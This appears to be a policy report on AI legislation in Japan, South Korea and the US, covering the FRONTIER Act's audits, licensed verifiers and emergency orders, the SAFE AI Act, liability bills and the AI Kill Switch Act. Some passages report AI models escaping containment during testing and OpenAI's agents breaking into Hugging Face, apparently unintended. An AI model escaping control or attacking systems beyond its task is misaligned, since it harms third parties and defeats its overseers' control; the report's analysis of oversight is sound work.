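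A company might still comply to avoid bad publicity or to stay on good terms with ministries that award contracts and subsidies. Customers can write the government's guidelines into their contracts, and a court might consult them when deciding whether a company was careless. Other laws, such as those on copyright and personal data, still carry penalties. The government must also review how the act is working, so companies know that ignoring it could lead to a tougher law.

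Japanese ministries have long relied on this kind of informal pressure, known as administrative guidance. But since 1994, a general law on administrative procedure has prohibited officials from punishing anyone for declining to follow such guidance. A ministry could not, for example, openly cut a company's subsidy for ignoring advice about AI. The approach therefore works best on companies that value their reputation in Japan, and less well on a foreign developer with little business there.

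In October 2025 the Japanese government asked OpenAI to avoid infringing copyright after people used its video generator, Sora 2, to make clips of famous anime characters. The effect of the request is hard to measure because OpenAI had already promised copyright owners more control. A trade group for Japanese publishers and studios was not satisfied and asked the company to stop training on its members' work without permission.

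In January 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from making sexualized images of real people, and sent the company written questions. X tightened its restrictions that month, but European regulators who could impose large fines were also investigating, so Japan may have benefited from penalties in other countries' laws.

### What the laws have produced so far

Japan's cabinet adopted its first basic plan in December 2025, the same month the headquarters issued its guidelines. The economy ministry then budgeted 387.3 billion yen (about $2.5 billion) for fiscal 2026 for domestic foundation models, data infrastructure and AI that controls robots and other machines. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party has shown little interest in adding penalties, and its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) calls for a shift from "More or Less Regulation" to "Designing Trust".

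Nonbinding rules like Japan's are common among countries without a frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of 20 such jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. None outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

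South Korea finished its enforcement decree the day before the act took effect and published detailed guidelines within days. Its national plan for 2026 to 2028 followed in February. Unusually, the plan criticizes the act it is based on. The presidential committee that wrote the plan found that the act's regulatory provisions lacked "clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency". The committee asked the science ministry to protect the people AI affects, not just users, and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and the businesses that use their systems.

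Support for industry has moved faster. Since July 2026, public agencies have had to consider AI products first when buying, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). The government also wants Korean models that can replace American ones if necessary. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports that Ha Jung-woo, who runs the presidential committee day to day, cited an American export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June as a reason to keep building them. Ha also wanted to review whether the national foundation model project could still narrow the gap with the frontier.

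Both businesses and campaigners have criticised the act. Korean start-ups complained that the rules were burdensome and said they were not ready for them. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade group, wanted responsibility to pass to any business that substantially modifies a general-purpose system for a high-impact use. Human rights groups had asked for bans on some uses of AI and for stronger protection of the people it affects. The day after the act took effect, four of these groups said it ignored citizens' safety and rights.

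Members of the National Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months by October 19, 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous four-year Assembly, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. They introduced nine bills to amend the act between June 22 and August 3. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes one that would let the government designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do, and a third would exempt simple photo editing from the labeling rules.

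### Promotion and regulation in one statute

Combining promotion with regulation helped South Korea's act pass. In 2023, a subcommittee approved an earlier version that included the principle of "allow first, regulate later". Campaigners objected, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle, and the bill lapsed in 2024. The next Assembly dropped the principle, kept the industrial support and the regulatory duties, and merged 19 bills with support from both main parties.

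Park calls this logrolling, where each side accepts what the other wants in order to get its own part passed. He writes that ministry officials privately suggested they mainly wanted the industrial policy, but needed the regulation to win over campaigners and progressive lawmakers. Park is not a neutral observer, since he advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the EU and later helped shape the presidential committee's criticism of the act. Still, the failure of the earlier bill supports his account.

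In making this bargain, lawmakers put speed ahead of careful drafting. The chairman of the Assembly's judiciary committee wanted to pass the act first and fix it later. Two of the act's paragraphs on labeling largely repeat each other. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher for the Assembly, told the November seminar that the act does too little to settle who pays when an AI agent causes harm, or how victims get compensation. He also warned against adding rules before assessing their costs.

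Not all of these flaws come from combining promotion and regulation. The EU's AI Act is mostly regulation, yet its definition of a serious incident is also badly drafted. The combination more clearly causes a conflict of interest, because one ministry must both expand the industry and police it. When companies complained, the ministry was able to reduce their duties through guidelines, without a vote in the Assembly. The US Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a similar conflict.

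Supporters of promotion have also criticized the act. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that usually favors light regulation, criticized the act's rigid research mandates and broad definitions. In November 2026 the presidential committee left open the possibility of a separate law for data centers, even though the act already has an article on them.

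Japan avoided these drafting problems by leaving out most duties, but it would need new legislation to punish a developer that ignored its guidance. South Korea already has a regulator, a compute threshold and a reporting duty that the Assembly can strengthen. The presidential committee now prefers amendments to the act over new AI laws, except in areas the act does not cover, such as defense.

A government working group began drafting amendments in September, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026). The grace period could end as early as January 22, 2027. Unless the ministry extends it or the Assembly moves quickly, companies will face fines under rules the government already plans to change.

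## The FRONTIER Act: federal audits and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would give the US government two powers over frontier models that California's SB 53 does not give the state. The government could make the biggest developers hire licensed reviewers to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, and it could temporarily stop work on a dangerous model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January, but Trahan has already revised it, and the main competing proposals have a similar structure.

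### From a 269-page draft to a bill

The bill began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members released on June 4, 2026. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call, and its provisions covered subjects as varied as layoffs, bank fraud and liquid cooling for data centers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*). It would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but harmful on balance because it would block so many state laws.

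On July 23 the same six members introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill. They narrowed its effect on state law, which won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. They also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours.

The sponsors cited failures that month to contain AI models during testing. A statement in the announcement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office called that week's escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

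### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill gives the compute threshold as 10^26 operations, the same as California's. A company's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years, including those of its affiliates.

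| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | The above, plus a public framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | All of the above, plus a licensed verifier |

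A company has to meet both tests to enter a tier. A developer with $3 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over the three years, for example, spends enough for the top tier but earns too little. It is therefore "large" but not "very large" and needs no licensed verifier.

A laboratory that spent the same $12 billion but had no revenue yet would not even count as "large", so it could train the most capable model in the world without publishing a framework or hiring an auditor. The revenue test is meant to protect small companies, but a company with $12 billion to spend is not small, and it can buy as much computing with investors' money as with revenue. A test based on spending alone would fit the bill's purpose better.

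The definition of an affiliate also needs to be fixed. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent company that owns a developer directly, even though the parent's revenue could determine the developer's tier.

### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's framework would cover mostly the same topics as in California, including how the company decides whether to use a model internally. California lets the company choose what to promise, but the act would have a federal official set minimum requirements. That official, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, would have 180 days to write them. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote.

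The company would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. The auditor needs relevant experience but not a government license. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted records, though the company can limit viewing to its own offices and restrict note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days.

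A company with a weak framework could get a clean report from these audits by following it exactly, as long as the framework met the federal minimum.

The rules on incidents are a clearer improvement on SB 53, which covers the theft of a model or loss of control over it only if someone dies or gets hurt. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

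OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company might argue that it never lost control because it could have switched the model off. One of the three break-ins that Anthropic found in its own logs probably would not have required a report, because it didn't involve a frontier model.

The reports would be confidential. State attorneys general could ask to receive them, but Congress would get only anonymized, aggregated information, once a year starting in January 2028.

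The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but the FRONTIER Act counts each day as a separate violation. A report 30 days late could cost a company $30 million. Both the US attorney general and state attorneys general who had opted in could sue, though a federal suit would pause a state's suit over the same violations.

### Licensed verifiers

A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the under secretary. The yearly auditor would check whether the company kept its promises, while the IVO would judge whether those promises and the company's actual safeguards are good enough. The IVO would have to consider models the company uses internally as well as those it releases.

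The IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to describe its response to the recommendations, and the IVO would have seven more to give an opinion on whether that response was enough. The government would also receive the opinion. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have to report again within seven days. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

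The bill does much less when an IVO finds the safeguards inadequate but the danger is not imminent. A company can be fined for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or not responding to its report, but the bill sets no penalty for failing the assessment. The company could reject the recommendations and release the model anyway. The under secretary's rules could specify when corrective action is mandatory, but refusing to take it is not on the list of punishable violations. Most of the pressure to fix the safeguards would come from the published report and from the company's own lawyers, who would not want to defend a client that had ignored a written warning.

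Verification would also start late. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would then have a year from the first license to hire an IVO. If Congress passed the bill on July 1, 2027, and the under secretary used the full 180 days, no company would need an IVO until late December 2028. The wait could be longer, because the bill sets no deadline for issuing the first license.

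The White House is moving faster. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

An IVO would have to decide whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each of them is. The natural way to compare them is to calculate the expected loss:

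expected loss = probability of a catastrophe × its cost

Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits. As in California, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. US agencies typically value preventing one death at around $13 million. An attack that killed 51 people and did $1 billion in damage would therefore cost about:

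51 × $13 million + $1 billion ≈ $1.7 billion

That is less than a tenth of the benefits, so the model would pass even if the attack were certain to happen.

A much worse disaster might not change the result. By the same measure, a pandemic that killed a million people would cost $13 trillion. If the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing it, the expected loss would be:

0.001 × $13 trillion = $13 billion

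The model would still pass, with $7 billion to spare.

The standard also doesn't require a developer to take precautions that are obviously worthwhile. A $100 million safeguard that halved the chance of that pandemic would prevent $6.5 billion in expected losses, but the model already passes without it. Negligence law often uses a better test, which is whether a precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent. Comparing totals also ignores who gains and who loses. The company and its customers would get most of the benefits, while anyone could die in the pandemic.

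The best reply is that the standard becomes strict once the verifier considers the worst cases. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would cost $130 trillion, so the model would pass only if its chance of causing one were below about 1 in 6,500. Because the mitigation must be adequate to "ensure" that benefits outweigh the risk, a verifier could reasonably require evidence that the chance is that low, which no existing test can provide. The verifier could also count only the benefits the model adds beyond those of safer models already on sale, and these might be a small part of the $20 billion. Some balancing is also hard to avoid, since a ban on any risk of catastrophe would probably rule out every frontier model.

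The result therefore depends on who has the burden of proof and which benefits count. The bill leaves both questions to the under secretary's rules and each IVO's methods. Two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This is odd, because the bill also tells the under secretary to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, which are the best reasons to lower a compute threshold. At the rate of improvement that Epoch AI estimated in 2024, with a halving about every eight months, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using an eighth as much in two years:

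10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations

The new model would be just as capable but far below the threshold. The agency could respond only by asking Congress for a new law.

A reasonable argument for the restriction is that it prevents an ambitious agency from extending its authority to start-ups and universities without a vote in Congress. But the European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, subject to a veto by legislators, and can also designate individual models below it. Congress can't copy that veto exactly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing a law. It could still let the under secretary designate individual models based on test results, which would give the agency much less power than letting it lower the threshold for everyone.

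### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover developers in all three tiers, including the laboratory with no revenue.

The secretary would start with a *provisional order*, which would require only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. To continue the restrictions, the secretary would have to issue a *final order* with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. A final order would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

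The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from receiving the request to hold it and decide. If both sides used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The secretary would have to show at the hearing that adequate evidence supported the order, but would also choose the hearing officer and make the decision.

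No court could review a provisional order before the secretary issued a final one, unless the company made a constitutional claim. A secretary could therefore halt a company's main product for 45 days, let the order expire and never have to defend the evidence before a judge. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a standard under which judges usually defer to the agency on technical questions.

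The legal trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk, is easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines it as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe. Under these definitions, a risk can be imminent even if the catastrophe itself is not near. A secretary could argue that any model capable of helping someone build a biological weapon qualifies as soon as its training ends. A court might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but only after a final order.

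Anyone who violated an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so an unconnected person who had already downloaded the model could keep running it.

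The bill would limit the executive branch as well as strengthen it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. The relevant congressional committees would receive a copy of each order within three days, which is much more than senators could get in the summer of 2026. An official could try to avoid these limits by giving a different reason, such as export control, and the developer would then have to convince a court that this reason was a pretext.

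### Verifiers that developers choose and pay

An IVO would depend on the companies it judged for its income. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling. If one agency wouldn't give a package of mortgages its top rating, the bank could go to another that would. Investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed.

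An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives more direct evidence. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this at a random selection of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. According to results published in 2013, these auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much each contributed. Smoke is also much easier to measure than the risk of a catastrophe, so an AI verifier who wanted to please a client would be harder to catch.

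Financial auditing is a more encouraging comparison. American companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a law passed after the Enron scandal bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and a public board inspects their work. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar ban for IVOs, so that an IVO cannot sell a developer fixes for the problems it finds.

The FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary write rules on conflicts of interest and check each IVO's independence before licensing it. It would also give IVOs a reason to report problems even at the risk of losing a client, because the under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

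That threat is weaker if there are only a few IVOs and clients. An IVO with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income if one left. The government might hesitate to close one of the few organizations able to do the work. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' staff, so the two groups often think about risk the same way.

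The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, because no small organization could insure itself against a disaster that cost billions of dollars. But fear of lawsuits helps keep accountants careful, and the bill relies on the license alone to keep IVOs careful.

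Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay mandatory fees into a common fund. A separate administrator would then choose and pay an IVO for each assessment, much as in Gujarat. Some of them work for organizations that evaluate AI and could benefit from such a fund, but the Gujarat results support the idea. Adding this fund would be a fairly small change to the FRONTIER Act, which already requires large developers to pay registration fees.

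The government could instead test the models itself. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in favor of IVOs, argues that adequate tests don't exist yet and that a licensed industry would attract the money and talent to develop them. This is a good argument for funding research, but it undermines the bill's plan for verification. If nobody knows how to test whether a model is safe enough, an IVO's approval doesn't mean much either. Kalkar and colleagues would let an IVO conclude that it had insufficient evidence, which would be more honest than requiring a verdict.

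Critics also object that the whole system focuses on catastrophes, while most people encounter AI through things like hiring software and public services. The FRONTIER Act leaves states free to regulate how businesses use AI, so this is more a limit on the bill's scope than a flaw. In any case, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028.

### Whistleblowers and agency capacity

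The June draft would have prohibited AI companies from retaliating against employees or contractors who reported violations of federal AI law. Workers fired in retaliation could have got their jobs back, with twice their lost pay plus interest. The July bill has no such protection. This is a serious omission, because auditors see what a company shows them, and an employee may be the only person who can tell them something is missing. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic when he gave his warning, but employees who want to keep their jobs would have to rely on other laws, including California's narrow protections.

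The sponsors' June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 through 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the usual federal salary scale allows. The July bill gives the licensing work to the new under secretary but authorizes no funding or special salaries. Its fees would cover only the cost of registering developers.

In the first 180 days, the under secretary would have to recruit a staff, write three sets of regulations and build secure systems for receiving reports. The under secretary would then have to license IVOs, read their assessments and advise the secretary on emergencies. CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026 was at most a tenth of the yearly sum in the June draft. Congress could provide the money in a separate spending bill, as it does for most agencies, but it could also pass the FRONTIER Act and not fund it.

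ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) assesses the bill's July text. A cosponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, soon wanted changes too. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that he was seeking rules on keeping models contained and a committee vote in September. LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists no action after its referral to two committees on July 23.

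### Trahan's revision and the SAFE AI Act

On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The new version would no longer displace stronger state laws. It still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three main bills that Hashim and colleagues compare. Obernolte has not signed on, though Trahan says they are still talking.

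Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) released an outline of a rival bill the same day. Their Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would also let states go further. Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors released a discussion draft of the full text on December 2, Targeted News Service reported.

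The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The July FRONTIER Act does not attach these consequences to a failed assessment. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people or organizations, so a victim such as Hugging Face would have a clearer route to compensation.

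The draft's most far-reaching powers concern the speed of development. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They consider the draft the strongest of the three bills, ahead of Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a license before release.

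Government evaluators would not depend on developers for their income, so the SAFE AI Act largely avoids the problem with IVOs. But it would need many more skilled public employees than the FRONTIER Act, and the government already has too few. Developers can pay evaluators far more than an ordinary federal salary, so people trained at CAISI could leave to work for the companies it oversees.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would take effect after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in July 2027, routine testing would begin around January 2029, slightly later than verification could start under the July FRONTIER Act. The delay would give CAISI time to hire people and write standards, but several generations of models would come out in the meantime.

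Obernolte is not sponsoring Trahan's revision, so Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills. Democrats will still need Republican votes to get a bill past a Senate filibuster next year, and President Trump could veto whatever passes.

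## Proposals to block, shut down or ban dangerous models

The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt a model only in an emergency. Other federal proposals range from voluntary testing to prison terms for anyone who builds a superintelligence. Only the mildest of them, an executive order, was in force in December 2026.

### Voluntary testing

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order seeking government review of AI models. Developers can choose to give the government access to a new model 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May because of concerns about competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

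The reviews mainly concern hacking. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks, and that a model with strong enough cyber capabilities counts as a "covered frontier model". A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses would apparently not qualify. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and help protect critical infrastructure, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. A power company, for example, could find and fix its own weak points before criminals had the same tool.

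The order expressly disclaims any power to require licenses or preclearance (Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). A developer can refuse the tests or release the model after a worrying result. Representative Don Beyer, who later sponsored the SAFE AI Act, criticized the order for what it still lets companies release (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

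In practice, developers may feel less free to refuse a review, because the government might block access to their models. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

### Mandatory tests that cannot stop a release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed the order, proposes a federal law requiring a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would test a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

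The requirement would start only once CAISI had enough skilled staff. Even then, if CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. For example, if three developers submitted models in the same week and CAISI had enough staff to test only one within a 30-day deadline, the other two models could go on sale untested.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology think tank, Khan (2026) objects that such a rule binds developers least when the evaluator is busiest, and would give the evaluator a limited extension instead. Khan also points out that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do all the assessments itself, without the private industry that OpenAI proposes building up to do some of them.

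Leaving the final decision with the developer avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers, which Khan accepts is a legitimate aim. Publishing the findings would also put pressure on the company, since customers and courts would know if it had ignored a warning. But that pressure matters most for harms a company can survive and pay for. If a released model helped someone start a pandemic, the published warning would only help to assign blame.

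The blueprint would also require companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those "involving deployed models". Six weeks later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which this requirement might not have covered.

Anthropic gave a different answer eight days after OpenAI. According to Khan, it proposed a system modeled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

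### The Senate draft and the duty of care

By September, Senate negotiators including John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were also considering a power to block releases. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the proposal would let the government stop the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also have displaced some state laws.

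The draft would put a *duty of care* on developers, meaning that they would have to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic risks. Negligence law already does something similar. People injured by a developer's carelessness can sue, but they have to prove that the developer owed them care, fell short of it and caused their injury. This works tolerably well for a car crash and badly for a catastrophe, partly because the company may not be able to pay. If a company worth $500 billion caused a pandemic that killed a million people, at the usual $13 million per life, it could cover only a small part of the loss:

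$500 billion ÷ $13 trillion ≈ 4 percent

A company that stands to pay 4 percent of the damage has too little financial reason to prevent the other 96 percent.

A statutory duty of care could apply before anyone is hurt. Under the Senate draft, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan. The developer would have to produce the evidence, whereas in a lawsuit the victim has to find it. A statute could also settle whether a developer owes a duty of care to strangers harmed by a criminal's misuse of its model, which courts in different states might decide differently.

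Unlike the FRONTIER Act's balancing test, the duty would probably also require any safeguard that cost much less than the harm it prevented. But "reasonable" has little settled meaning in such a new industry. Developers would argue that they had done what their competitors do, though courts don't have to accept that argument. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs lacked them at the time. Judges understood what a radio did and what it cost, but they would find it much harder to decide how much testing is enough for a frontier model.

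*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators also disagreed over who should test the models. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do it. Supporters told Gold that this was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). But the talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

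### Who pays when an agent causes harm

Some members of Congress have proposed liability instead. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. Hawley said the bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to people who use an agent to commit crimes.

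The criminal part addresses a gap. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard written for human criminals (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face, but apparently nobody at OpenAI intended them to.

The outcome of a civil case depends heavily on how much fault the victim has to prove. Under a recklessness standard, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI knew of a serious danger and ignored it. The irregular activity that OpenAI had detected in May would be important evidence. Under negligence, Hugging Face would only have to show that a careful developer would have built a better sandbox. Ohm recommended strict liability, under which OpenAI would have to pay for the damage however careful it had been.

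Strict liability suits cases where victims can't observe what the company does and the company knows far more about the risk. It also gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. However, like SB 1047, it could discourage developers from releasing models for download. A recklessness standard avoids that problem but would let many careless developers escape liability. Even strict liability would not fully compensate victims of a disaster if the damages exceeded what the company could pay.

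In October a House Democrat proposed another draft to make it easier for victims to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would require models to be tested before release. Its current text dates from September 29, 2025. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the senators were still pressing for a vote on that version a year later.

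The U.S. Senate text would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has supercomputers and people with security clearances. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and parameters. The department's testers would try to break the model's safeguards with at least the skill of a sophisticated attacker.

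A developer that refused could not release the model, even as a free download. It would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum.

However, the bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests. A company that cooperated fully could release a model even after the department concluded that it was dangerous. In that respect the bill is weaker than the Senate negotiators' draft. It also sets no deadline for finishing the tests and doesn't define "participate". If participating included waiting for the results, the department could block a model indefinitely by never finishing the tests. A developer could reasonably read the text either way, so Congress should specify whether participating includes waiting for the results.

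The department would have to measure how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", but the definition is too broad for this. It includes any "loss-of-control scenario", a term that covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this includes a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200, so every model would score close to 100 percent. The definition also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which a laboratory cannot test for in advance because it depends on how millions of people use a model.

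The bill is better seen as preparation for a later law. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system covering standards, licenses and continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. It would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by MIRI, a research nonprofit that wants an international halt to the race toward superintelligence, welcomed the bill mainly because it would create an institution that governments could build on.

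### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in July to ensure that companies can turn off their models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company offers the technology to others through a hosted service and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The Department of Homeland Security could change these definitions by rule every year.

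A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. In a serious incident, the department could order any of these steps, provided the order was proportionate. It could also consider milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or restoring an earlier version. The milder options matter because a hospital or power grid that relied on the model might suffer more from a sudden shutdown than from the original fault.

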